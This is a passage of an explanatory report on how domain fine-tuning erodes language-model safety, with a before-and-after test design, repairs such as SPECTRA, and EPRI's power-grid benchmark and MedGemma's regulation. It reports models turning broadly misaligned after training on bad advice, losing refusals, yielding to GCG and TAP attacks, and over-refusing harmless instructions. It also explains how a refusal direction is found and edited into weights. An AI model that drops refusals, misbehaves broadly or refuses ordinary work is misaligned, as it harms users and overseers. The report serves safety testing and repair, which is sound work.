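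Wrong professional advice has the same effect. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 generated questions in each of several fields, including health, law and personal finance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misbehaviour. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones, and a consortium's reviewers are also more likely to miss them.

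Larger models can also become misaligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised Llama 3.3 70B's share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a rate above 40% for OLMo 3 7B after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The misbehaviour was most common on questions about safety and harm, but also appeared in everyday advice about relationships.

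Choosing a base model carefully may not prevent misalignment after domain training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining data differed in its content about AI. All four, including the one that had behaved best beforehand, became misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advocacy of extreme sports.

These experiments used datasets of bad advice, whereas a hospital's archive might contain a few outdated guidelines among thousands of sound ones. Diluting the bad advice seems to help. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed bad advice half and half with ordinary conversation and trained six models on the result. Only one, a Qwen3 8B model trained on risky financial advice, showed significant misalignment, at 18%. That is still a serious failure rate, so the builder cannot rely on dilution alone. Data contributors should check for wrong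 and outdated answers before sharing their data, and the tests should include questions outside the field.

### Why the results differ

The content of the training data explains part of the variation. Paramkusham's legal data consisted largely of exercises in choosing the right court holding from a list and finding clauses in contracts, and training on it changed the compliance rates of the two refusing models by less than two points. Alpaca's open-ended instructions are much more like the harmful requests in a benchmark, since both require the model to write something for the user. A consortium that trains a conversational assistant should probably expect more damage to safety than one that trains a document classifier.

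The training method also affects safety, as the gap between LoRA and full training shows, and so does anything the training service adds. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own interface, the model's harmfulness score fell, and they suspect that OpenAI applies extra safeguards during or after training. A builder who fine-tunes downloaded weights does not get such safeguards from a training service.

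Model size does not reliably predict how domain training affects safety. The larger version of MedGemma did better on safety than its base model, and the smaller version did worse. But in Liu, Li and colleagues' *JMedEthicBench* (2026), medical training lowered the safety score of Qwen3 32B (from 6.40 to 4.85 out of 10) more than that of Qwen3 8B (from 5.60 to 4.50).

The studies also measured different failures, such as a robot obeying an order to ignore an alarm (a failure to refuse) and a chatbot wrongly telling a patient not to worry (a failure to express doubt). Improvement on one is weak evidence of improvement on the other. Doshi found almost no correlation (−0.065) between factual accuracy and risky language on 50 questions with answers that physicians had broken down into individual claims. A high score on a sector's accuracy benchmark therefore cannot replace a safety test.

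### A before-and-after test

The test is meant to show what domain training changed, so everything else should stay the same. A workable procedure has six steps.

1. Record the exact version of the base model and of the domain model, including numerical precision. Give both the same system prompt and sampling settings, and turn off any filters. Test the finished product with its filters separately.
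2. Assemble the prompts. Public benchmarks can supply general hazards such as violence, fraud and cyberattacks. The coordinator's members should write the domain hazards, including legitimate questions to which a wrong answer would be dangerous. Some prompts should be harmless but resemble harmful ones, to catch a model that refuses too much.
3. Write down what counts as a failure and how large a rise is acceptable, before anyone sees a result.
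4. Run every prompt on both models, several times if the product will give varied answers. Repeat the domain training with different random seeds where the budget allows, and test each resulting model.
5. Grade the answers without showing the grader which model wrote them, and have people check the automatic grades.
6. Compare the models hazard by hazard, because an average can hide a rise in one hazard behind a fall in another.

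If the builder started from the raw pretrained model, that model is a poor benchmark for refusals because it rarely refused requests in the first place. The instruction-tuned version of the same base is a better benchmark because it shows the refusal behavior the builder could have started with.

One useful way to write the harmless prompts is to follow Nakao and Takemoto, who rewrote each of their 270 harmful instructions as a harmless one of similar length and structure that the robot could carry out. A model that refused both versions had not become safer in any useful sense.

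Repeated training runs are needed because the random seed alone can change how safe a model appears in tests. Fraser and colleagues trained 150 checkpoints from two small models that they describe as instruction-tuned, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the same model, data and settings produced a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Paramkusham saw a wider spread with one attempted repair, where three seeds gave compliance rates of 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5%.

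A single trained model can also respond differently to the same request. When Fraser and colleagues asked one model twice for an abusive message about Asian students, it refused and criticised the request the first time, but wrote the message the second time. Higher sampling temperatures, which make a model's wording more varied, raised the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. The test should use the settings available to users.

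A consortium needs several training runs to claim that a training recipe is safe or that one repair works better than another, because the result of a single run may be due to its random seed. If it only wants to approve one set of weights for release, it must test those weights thoroughly, and other runs are secondary. Five runs on the scale of Thomson's final one could cost more than $2 million in computing alone. Repeating a shorter version of the training is a reasonable compromise, though it may miss damage that builds up over a long run.

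Human checking can take less work than it sounds. If both models get the same prompts, only the prompts on which their grades differ affect the comparison, and people can read all of those. They should also read a random sample of the rest, because a faulty grader can make the same mistake about both models. Even a small grading error rate matters a great deal when harmful answers are rare. If 3% of a model's answers are harmful and the grader flags those answers and 3% of the safe ones, the measured rate will be about twice the real one.

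People who know the field must do the checking. Hui and colleagues spent just over $18,000 on expert annotation for the 2,635 prompts they kept, or about $7 each. At that rate, 750 prompts would cost around $5,000. Specialists in power-line switching may charge more, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of training.

Builders can run most of this test because they hold both sets of weights. They should not write the domain prompts or set the threshold alone, because they could then train towards the test. The coordinator is better placed to keep the prompts secret and decide whether the model has passed. A deployer with access only to the finished product cannot repeat the training, but can still run the same prompts on the product and the public base model.

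### How many prompts the test needs

Suppose that the base model gives harmful answers to 3% of prompts and the consortium wants to detect a rise to 6%. It chooses 95% confidence, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. It also chooses 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If each model answers its own separate set of prompts, the number needed for each model is approximately

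n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the base model's rate and p₂ is the domain model's. The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen confidence and power. With p₁ = 0.03 and p₂ = 0.06, the terms in square brackets sum to 0.0855 and the denominator is 0.0009, which gives about 750 prompts per model.

Many published tests are smaller than this. With 200 prompts per model, the chance of detecting the same rise is only about 30%, so a builder who found "no significant change" would have learned very little.

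Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number. Some prompts are simply harder than others, and pairing removes that source of variation. Let b be the share of prompts on which only the base model fails, and c the share on which only the domain model fails. The formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (c − b)²] / (c − b)²

If the domain model fails wherever the base model does and also on another 3% of prompts, b is zero, c is 0.03, and about 250 prompts are enough. If half of the base model's failures disappear and new ones replace them, b is 0.015, c is 0.045, and the test needs about 515 prompts. If the two models' failures are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed, which is again about 750. Since the builder rarely knows in advance how far the failures will overlap, 750 is a sensible starting point. When the models differ on only a handful of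 prompts, an exact statistical test is safer than this approximation.

The prompts need to differ in substance, because 750 rewordings of ten questions are closer to ten prompts than to 750. Running the same prompts on models from five training runs shows how much the runs vary, but it does not multiply the sample size by five.

The calculation also applies to only one hazard at a time. If a consortium tests ten separate hazards at 95% confidence and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The consortium can use a stricter standard for each hazard or use fresh prompts to retest any hazard that raises an alarm.

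To approve a model, the consortium needs evidence that any rise is small; failing to detect a rise is not enough. It can set a margin, such as three percentage points, and require the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rise to fall below it. With 750 separate prompts per model and a measured rate of 3% for both, the upper end is about 1.7 points, so the domain model would pass.

Some failures are unacceptable even once, such as telling a technician that a live line is safe to touch. If a model has no failures in 750 prompts, its true failure rate could still be about 0.4%, or one in 250. If that is too high, the consortium should test many more prompts on that task or not use the model for it.

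### Repairing a model that fails

The deployer can act fastest but has the weakest tools. It can block a topic, add a filter or change the instructions that accompany every request. Nakao and Takemoto changed the instructions for 17 models that had broken the rules more than 80% of the time, adding a reminder to act as a responsible AI. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminder also made MedGemma 4B refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%, which would make it useless as a nurse's assistant.

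A builder can repair a model's safety by retraining it on examples of refusals, and sometimes very few are enough. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Scores on general benchmarks mostly held up, although one model lost more than ten points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The models had 7 and 8 billion parameters, so ten examples may not be enough to repair a much larger model after months of domain training.

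Paramkusham tried three repairs, and none reduced harmful compliance in the two models with working refusals. One of them, mixing safety data into the domain training, raised harmful compliance by 9.6 points on average, probably because the "safety" data came from a general set of preferred answers, most of which were helpful replies rather than refusals. Training Gemma 2 2B on such data alone raised its compliance from 1.5% to 24.5%. Another repair, preference training, had no effect because the model barely learned to tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Builders should therefore read their safety examples before using them.

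For professional hazards, someone also has to decide what the model should refuse. *PolicyAlign* (2026) describes a way to train a model from written safety policies when good examples are scarce. On Qwen2.5 7B, the method had the lowest harmfulness scores of the approaches compared on two legal benchmarks, and it improved medical safety while largely preserving medical ability. The method suits a consortium because its members can write down their professional rules more easily than produce thousands of example answers.

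Emergent misalignment is harder to reverse. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, researchers adjusted the damaged Llama 3.3 70B model's internal activity towards honesty each time it answered. The share of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to 24.2% with one version of the method and to 20.8% with another. Both rates are still far too high for a bank. A builder that finds this fault would do better to remove the bad data and retrain from the base model.

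Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Ohio State University developed SPECTRA, a way to repair a domain model's safety without retraining it (*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*). SPECTRA copies a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that produces refusals, from the base model into the domain model.

To find the direction, the repairer runs harmful and harmless prompts through the base model and subtracts the average activity on the harmless ones from the average on the harmful ones. This gives a candidate for each layer and position in the prompt. The repairer keeps the candidate that best suppresses refusals when removed and causes them when added. The next step is to run harmful prompts through the domain model and find the part of its output that is most active on them. The repairer then changes selected weight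 matrices according to

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

where W is the original matrix, r is the base model's refusal direction, Π keeps only the part of the output that is active on harmful prompts, and α sets the strength. A harmful request produces a lot of activity in that part, so the change pushes the model strongly towards refusal. A harmless request produces little, and the answer stays almost the same.

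Chhabra and colleagues tested the method on five public domain models built on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the repair, first for requests from the model's own field and then for requests modified by GCG, an automated attack that adds optimised text.

| Domain model | Requests from its own field | GCG attack |
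|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8 → 11.6 | 31 → 6 |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0 → 6.5 | 66 → 43 |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5 → 7.1 | 62 → 47 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0 → 5.4 | 36 → 0 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8 → 7.0 | 66 → 1 |

The method worked best on the Gemma models and did little for the financial Llama. False refusals barely changed, and the largest rise was 1.3 points, in the financial Gemma. That model also lost five points on BoolQ, and the success rate of another attack, TAP, against it rose from 8% to 10%. The researchers had to tune the strength and other settings separately for each model, and they wrote the legal and financial test prompts themselves, so a builder should confirm the result on prompts not used in the tuning.

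SPECTRA's design also limits it to restoring refusals that the base model had, so a raw pretrained model is no use as the source. It doesn't help when a model answers a legitimate question with the wrong drug dose, because the model should give the correct dose rather than refuse.

Each repair depends on access that only some of the parties have.

| Step | What it requires | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
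| Block a topic or add a filter | Control of the product | Deployer, or the cloud host if the contract allows |
| Correct bad training data | Knowledge of the source documents | Data contributor |
| Write rules on what to refuse | Professional expertise | Coordinator and its members |
| Retrain on corrected data, refusals or written rules | Domain weights, training code and computing power | Builder |
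| Apply SPECTRA | Weights of both models and sets of test prompts | Builder; others only if they also have the domain weights |
| Approve the repaired version | Secret test prompts and the agreed threshold | Coordinator for release, deployer for local use |

The base developer is missing from the table because it can correct only its own next release. A coordinator or a large utility with capable engineers could apply SPECTRA without waiting for the builder if the domain weights are open. If the weights are closed, everyone else depends on the builder, so the consortium's contract should specify how quickly the builder must respond.

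Whoever makes the repair should then rerun the whole before-and-after test, including for hazards where the model had seemed safe, because fixing one fault can cause others. Thomson Reuters found this when it corrected its base model's political slant.

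## Energy: who tests the power industry's model

Someone has to write the questions for a before-and-after test, run it and decide whether the model has passed. EPRI, which leads the Open Power AI Consortium, is the obvious candidate in the power industry. It has written a large benchmark of power-industry questions and tested general AI models on it. EPRI is also helping to build the consortium's model, which it plans to test in the same way.

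### The consortium's written tasks

EPRI launched the consortium on 20 March 2025. Its press release, published by AIwire (2025), announced a first set of power-industry models that it had developed with NVIDIA and Articul8. The early members listed by the American Public Power Association include Duke Energy, Con Edison, the Tennessee Valley Authority and the French grid operator RTE, as well as Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. By June 2026 the consortium had more than 250 members, over 120 of them utilities and energy companies, according to Bolo AI (2026), a start-up that joined that month.

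Membership commits a company to very little. EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Kickoff* (2025) says a company can join by signing a memorandum of understanding. Members then choose how to take part, for example by sharing data, giving money or coming to meetings, according to EPRI's *About Us*. A utility's membership is therefore not evidence that its engineers have checked anything.

An invitation-only group of senior executives advises on strategy, and each member sends one representative to a wider committee. Specialists do the detailed work in three groups. EPRI's *Domain-specific Model Work Group* sets six tasks for the group that builds the model:

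1. Develop the model and choose its data and training methods.
2. Gather well-governed industry data "to ensure accuracy, reliability, and safety".
3. Help develop open-source and proprietary versions.
4. Use members' expertise to improve the model's performance and find uses to train it for.
5. Benchmark the model's performance and track its progress.
6. Report to the committee of members' representatives.

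Only the second task mentions safety, as a reason for choosing data carefully. Careful selection helps because an outdated switching procedure in the training data can become a wrong instruction to a technician. But it cannot show whether the trained model will help someone plan an attack on a substation. The fifth task would be the natural place to test for that, but it covers only performance. None of the six tasks covers approving a release or correcting a fault found later.

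The other two groups do some safety-related work. According to EPRI's *Work Groups*, one ranks possible uses by value, feasibility and risk, and sets up protected environments for trying them out. The second writes guidance on deploying and maintaining AI models at a utility. Members may well do more testing than these descriptions suggest, but no one has promised to do it, so a utility cannot rely on it.

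The risk ranking matters because mistakes would do much more harm in some of the proposed uses than in others. NVIDIA describes using the model to help with permits and with interconnection studies, which examine whether the grid can take a new power plant. In an interview with the trade magazine POWER, Jeremy Renshaw, who directs EPRI's AI work, also suggested assistants for system operators and help with setting switches and relays. A relay detects a fault and triggers the breaker that disconnects the line. A wrong relay setting can therefore leave a faulty line live, which is more dangerous than the delay caused by a mistake in a permit application.

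### Which base model the consortium uses

The consortium has not said publicly which base model it used. NVIDIA's launch account describes training on EPRI's proprietary engineering data with hundreds of NVIDIA H100 chips, but does not name the base model. When the consortium began, Renshaw described the model as an "early 'alpha' model" still in training with human feedback, according to Latitude Media's *EPRI launches consortium to wrangle the wild west of power sector AI*.

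Articul8 has been more open about a model of its own. AWS's *Articul8 AI bridges the industrial expertise gap with specialized Llama 4 models* (2026) describes continued pretraining on "Llama-4-Maverick base models", followed by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it describes no safety tests. "Base models" usually means the raw pretrained version. If AWS uses the term that way, Articul8 had to teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

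This may not be the consortium's model, since AWS does not mention EPRI or the consortium. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, after the consortium had announced its first models, so the partners almost certainly built those on something else. They could have switched to Llama 4 later, in which case their members would have to deal with Meta's ban on using it to operate critical infrastructure.

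AWS also describes Articul8's best-known result, an accuracy of 88%, in two ways, first as the model's accuracy in identifying equipment failures and then as its overall score on Articul8's own energy benchmark. The second description is more likely to be correct, because AWS also breaks the benchmark result down by topic. A benchmark score of 88% does not mean that the model will correctly diagnose 88% of broken transformers.

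Far more is public about EnergyGPT, a much smaller project. In *Towards EnergyGPT*, Chebbi and Kolade (2025) describe how their company, Fitila Technologies, built it from Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one version by changing all the weights and another with LoRA. The training mix was 82.9% scientific papers, 15.7% energy-related text from a public collection called The Pile, and 1.4% general text. They had human experts rate answers and used the ratings to calibrate an AI judge. Both versions beat the base model on most energy tasks.

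A utility can learn from the paper which base model to investigate and how little general text the builders used to preserve the model's other skills. But Chebbi and Kolade do not list a safety test among their contributions. They had already compared their model with the base model, and with little extra work they could have included harmful requests to see whether training had changed the model's responses.

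| | Consortium's model | Articul8's energy model | EnergyGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Not named | Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Training data | EPRI's proprietary data, without a breakdown | "Technical and scientific" texts | Sources and shares listed |
| Accuracy | No published score | 88% on Articul8's benchmark | Better than its base on most energy tasks |
| Safety tests | None published | None described by AWS | None among the listed contributions |

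### How EPRI's benchmark works

EPRI announced its first benchmark results on 9 December 2025. According to EPRI (2025), 94 experts produced more than 2,100 questions and answers on 35 power-industry subjects, using public sources that included EPRI's own reports. The test has three phases, which EPRI (2026) describes as increasingly realistic:

1. The model answers multiple-choice questions from what it learned in training, with no outside tools.
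2. It answers the same questions with access to web search. The difference between the two scores is the effect of the search.
3. It answers some of the questions again in its own words, without a list of options.

EPRI runs each phase three times per model and reports the median score with a 95% confidence interval. According to EPRI Journal, experts can also review answers on high-stakes or borderline questions. EPRI runs the tests with Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Inspect is free, so another organisation could repeat the test if it had the questions and scoring rules.

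For its main comparisons, EPRI gives harder questions more weight. An easy question, suitable for an early-career engineer, counts once. A medium one counts twice and an expert-level one three times. The weighted score is

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where xᵢ is the score on question i and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose a test has 100 questions at each level, and a model gets 90 easy, 80 medium and 50 hard ones right. Its plain score is 73%, but its weighted score is (90 + 160 + 150) / 600, or 67%.

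Weighting questions by difficulty is a sensible way to measure expertise, but difficulty is a poor guide to danger. A question about whether a technician must test a line for voltage before touching it would be easy, so it would count for a third as much as a hard question about long-term planning, even though a wrong answer could kill someone. A safety score would need to weight questions by the harm a wrong answer could cause.

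### What the models scored

EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) gives weighted scores for four closed models in all three phases.

| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with web search | Open answers with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |

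Grok 4 is slightly ahead in the first column, where the differences are small, but 15 points behind GPT-5 in the last column. A utility that chose a model by its multiple-choice results might have picked the worst of the four for its engineers, whose questions don't come with answer choices.

EPRI reports an average drop of 27 percentage points from multiple-choice to open questions. Lucky guesses explain only a small part of this drop. If each question has four options, a model that can answer 81% of the questions without the options and picks at random on the rest will score about 86%, so guessing adds roughly five points. The options probably also help by cueing the right answer or letting the model rule out absurd ones.

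EPRI reports that the top models scored 46 to 71% on expert-level open questions. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) gives 63% for GPT-5 and 46 to 59% for the others. The top scores differ, perhaps because the two accounts cover different test settings. In both accounts, the best model got more than a quarter of the hardest questions wrong.

Web search raised scores by only 2 to 4%, and EPRI warns that it can also bring in irrelevant or misleading material. The gain may be small partly because the models already did well on multiple choice.

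Open-weight models were not far behind the leaders on multiple choice. In the November 2025 slides, Llama 4 Maverick scored 80% and gpt-oss-120b 76%, against 86% for the leaders. EPRI's *How Accurate Are Today's Generative AI Models* (2025) puts the top open models at about 81%. EPRI recorded the exact version of Llama it tested, an instruction-tuned copy at reduced numerical precision, so a builder can check whether the score applies to its own files. But the slides give no open-answer scores for either model. If Llama's score fell by the average 27 points on open-answer questions, it would get only about half of them right.

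Articul8's 88% and Llama's 80% come from different sets of questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether domain training improved accuracy. Articul8 or EPRI could measure the difference by running both models on the same questions.

These results are all for 2025 models, and newer ones may do considerably better. EPRI now keeps the benchmark on a website and adds models as it evaluates them, so a utility choosing a model should look there first. The consortium's own model still had no score in July 2026, when EPRI told readers to "stay tuned" for it in *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*. In early December 2026, EPRI's publication list included the benchmark report but no domain model or model card from the consortium.

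### EPRI as builder and examiner

EPRI's chief AI officer, Remi Raphael, described the December results as "independent benchmarking". That is fair for GPT-5 or Grok 4, which EPRI did not build, but it will not be fair when EPRI tests the consortium's model. EPRI supplies that model's training data and leads the group responsible for both developing and benchmarking it, so a poor score would embarrass the people who publish it.

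Contamination is also a risk, because the benchmark questions come partly from EPRI's reports and the model trains on EPRI's engineering data. A general model might also have trained on some of the public reports, but EPRI's material would make up a larger share of the EPRI model's training data. With contamination, the EPRI model's score would overstate how well it handles a problem that EPRI has never written about.

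In EPRI's defence, few other organisations could have persuaded 94 specialists to write questions, and writing a good test of grid protection requires understanding it. A developer should also test its own model before anyone else does, which is a problem only if no one else tests it afterwards.

EPRI could deal with most of this cheaply. Staff outside the model group could write a new, secret set of questions and check it for overlap with the training data. A consortium member that had no part in building the model could then run the test. EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium* lists several plausible candidates, including Sandia National Laboratories and Virginia Tech. As members, they are not complete outsiders, but they would have less reason than EPRI to hope for a high score.

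The consortium would also have to tell the examiner which base model it used, so that the examiner could compare it with the consortium's version. The examiner should have the authority to delay a release, because a bad result is much less useful after a hundred utilities have installed the model.

### What an accuracy test leaves out

Renshaw argues that a model trained for the power industry will give safer answers because it interprets the industry's language correctly. A general model might misinterpret "islanding", when part of a grid runs separately from the rest, or "black start", when a power station restarts without outside electricity. This is a good argument about mistakes, because a model that misinterprets "black start" should not be used to help an operator after a blackout.

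It does not cover misuse. A model that knows more about restarting a grid may also be more useful to someone trying to prevent a restart. EPRI predicted in its kickoff slides that a domain model would probably get worse in other technical fields. The model's refusals could also weaken, as they did in some of the medical and financial models, and a benchmark of legitimate questions would not detect that change. The misuse prompts should name real kinds of grid equipment. Their harmless counterparts are especially important here because engineers have good reasons to ask how substations fail.

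The consortium wants to help utilities deploy AI with their own proprietary data. Depending on how a builder uses that data, a model could reveal one utility's network details to another utility's staff. The model group plans to use anonymised and synthetic data where appropriate, which should reduce the risk. A builder can test for leaks by planting invented records in the training data, such as a substation that does not exist, and then trying to make the model reproduce them. If it does, it may also reproduce real records.

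Accuracy scores also don't measure overconfidence. A score of 67% doesn't show whether the model expressed doubt about the other 33% of questions. A technician can handle "I'm not sure, check the switching order" much more safely than a wrong order of steps stated confidently.

A different scoring rule would reveal the difference. Give one point for a right answer, zero for declining to answer, and take away k points for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability p should answer only if

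p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 9, each wrong answer loses 9 points, so the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 67 right, while another answers 50 and gets 48 right. The first has the higher accuracy over all 100 questions, but under the new rule it scores 67 − 9 × 33 = −230, and the second scores 48 − 9 × 2 = 30. The members would have to choose k for each kind of task, because they know how much harm a wrong answer can do. A high k makes sense for isolating a power line, and a low one for summarising a report.

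Given these limits, EPRI Journal sensibly advises utilities to begin with low-consequence work in which errors are easy to spot, and to require human review of anything that affects safety, reliability or compliance. This leaves much of the remaining work to the utilities, and many do not seem ready for it. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who says most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. Such a utility would struggle to report a fault to EPRI in enough detail for anyone to repair it.

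EPRI plans to test AI assistants in pilots at member utilities and to measure trust and operational impact as well as accuracy. Those pilots would be a good place to add tests for leaks and overconfidence. Misuse tests should come before any utility receives the model.

### Grid rules and the Homeland Security framework

The binding rules for the North American grid apply mainly to the companies that run it. In the United States, the federal energy regulator FERC has certified NERC to develop and enforce reliability standards, as NERC explains in its comments on AI and energy. The standards cover the bulk power system (large power stations and the high-voltage network) and generally leave out local distribution.

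NERC's security standards apply to "responsible entities", such as the owners and operators of large grid facilities. The standards require these companies to control access to important computer systems, protect sensitive information about those systems and manage risks from suppliers. A utility that connects an AI model to such a system therefore remains responsible for the connection. EPRI and Articul8 do not take on that duty by training the model, although a utility can demand security commitments from them in a contract.

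In March, FERC (2026) approved revised versions of 11 of these standards to let utilities use virtualization, which means running several separate computer systems on shared hardware. The changes may make it easier to host a model securely, but they do not address how often a model may give wrong advice.

Some people in the industry have suggested treating AI agents like cleared staff, who can work on critical systems after background checks and training. A contributor to Energy Central, a website for power-industry professionals, strongly opposes this, arguing that nobody can fully audit a language model or be sure that a problem has gone for good. The objection is strongest against giving a model control of the grid. It is weaker against an assistant that drafts an answer for an engineer to check, provided the engineer does check it.

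A framework that the Department of Homeland Security published on 14 November 2024 is the closest thing to an American plan for dividing these responsibilities. According to Akin's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024), it is meant to set out roles for AI safety in critical infrastructure. It recommends separate responsibilities for each of five groups, which are cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector.

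A consortium does not fit this scheme well. The base developer and the builder both count as AI developers, although only the base developer knows what went into the original model. EPRI is partly a developer and partly a representative of the owners and operators, and the scheme has no group for coordinators. European members such as EDF also face the question of who counts as the model's provider under EU law.

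The framework is also voluntary, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes, so a utility could not force a developer to follow it. The department wrote it partly to complement President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *DHS roles and responsibilities framework for Artificial Intelligence in critical infrastructure* still records the framework as adopted and shows no later change. The department had intended to keep revising it, according to WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024). For now, the framework is mainly useful as a starting point for contracts in which EPRI, the builder and each utility could agree to specific tests and repair deadlines.

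## Medicine: developers, regulators and hospitals

Utilities can use a power-industry model without a regulator's approval. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence before a company sells a product, but only if it counts as a medical device. Many hospital tools do not, so hospitals must rely on the developer's tests or run their own. Google's open-weight medical model, MedGemma, is a useful example because Google states which duties it leaves to others.

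### What Google leaves to MedGemma's adapters

Google trained MedGemma from its general model Gemma 3. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) covers a version with 4 billion parameters that reads images and text, and a text-only version with 27 billion. Google DeepMind describes MedGemma as a starting point for developers, who are supposed to validate and adapt it for their own use, and does not intend the outputs to directly inform diagnosis or treatment. Google says in its developer documentation that MedGemma "isn't yet clinical-grade" at interpreting images. A hospital that downloaded the model and let doctors consult it about patients without first validating and adapting it would be going against Google's guidance.

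Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) require anyone who distributes MedGemma or a derived model to seek regulatory authorization where applicable. The terms set no test or pass mark of their own, but they forbid any use that could lead a health regulator to treat Google as the "manufacturer" of a medical device. The manufacturer must prove that a device is safe and deal with faults after sale, so Google is making sure that someone else has that role.

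Google can end its agreement with an adapter if it reasonably concludes that a regulator may see Google as the manufacturer. The adapter must then delete MedGemma and everything derived from it. A hospital consortium should therefore keep the data and code it would need to repeat its training on another base model. Google also excludes liability for direct damages, which goes further than Meta's exclusions for Llama 4. Adapters must cover Google's costs if their use of the model injures someone.

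Google's published evidence is mainly about medical knowledge. The technical report gives results on question sets such as MedQA, which comes from licensing exams, and on AgentClinic, which simulates consultations. Google lists interviewing patients as a possible use, but it has not evaluated the newer MedGemma 1.5 for conversations of more than one turn, according to Hugging Face's *MedGemma 1.5 model card*. Anyone who builds an interviewing tool on that version has to produce the evidence for that use themselves.

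Outsiders have published some tests. InfoQ (2025) reports that a clinician, Vikas Gaur, gave the 4B model a chest X-ray from a patient with confirmed tuberculosis, which it interpreted as normal. One image is very little evidence about the error rate. Nakao and Takemoto's robot study, which had mixed results for MedGemma, used far more prompts. Neither test provides the validation Google asks for, which is of an adapted product used on a particular group of patients. Google's terms do not require adapters to publish that validation, so a hospital has to ask for it before buying.

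### A university model

Meditron, a family of medical models from the Swiss university EPFL, began in 2023 with versions of Llama 2. Its developers recommended against medical use without much more testing, including randomised trials, so a hospital got no more assurance from EPFL than it gets from Google.

The newer MeditronFO is easier to inspect. EPFL built it from fully open base models, including OLMo, EuroLLM and Apertus, whose training data is public. A hospital can therefore check whether that data contains exam questions or lacks guidelines. MedGemma's users cannot do this because Gemma 3's training data is not public. EPFL also helped make Apertus, so its researchers know how both that base model and the MeditronFO version built on it were trained.

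Open data does not make a model behave well, though, and the Meditron3 models did poorly in the robot study. A university that releases a research model also has no customers for whom it must fix the model. If a start-up turns MeditronFO into a product, the start-up will have to test, document and fix it.

### When a medical model becomes a device

US law looks at what a product is for, whichever model is inside. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Two law firms set out the conditions, in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). In simplified form, the software must meet all four:

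1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations that support a health professional's decision.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A product that uses MedGemma could be a medical device or exempt, depending on what it does. One that looks for tuberculosis on X-rays is a device, but one that uses the text model to compare a patient's record with a published guideline and show the doctor the relevant passages may be exempt. Software for patients is generally a device, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulation and ethics.

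The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in January, when its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) replaced guidance from 2022. The agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional, as National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) explains. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* gives the example of a tool that works from text, without analysing the image, and proposes a specific diagnosis for a professional to review. The FDA would have regulated that tool under the old guidance.

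*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the new guidance does not specifically mention AI. This makes the fourth condition hard to apply to a language model. A doctor can check a guideline or a blood result that the model cites, but nobody can check billions of parameters, and the model's written explanation may not match how it reached the answer. A builder that wants the exemption should make the model quote its sources. The builder should also test whether doctors catch wrong recommendations, because a busy doctor may accept a plausible answer without opening the source.

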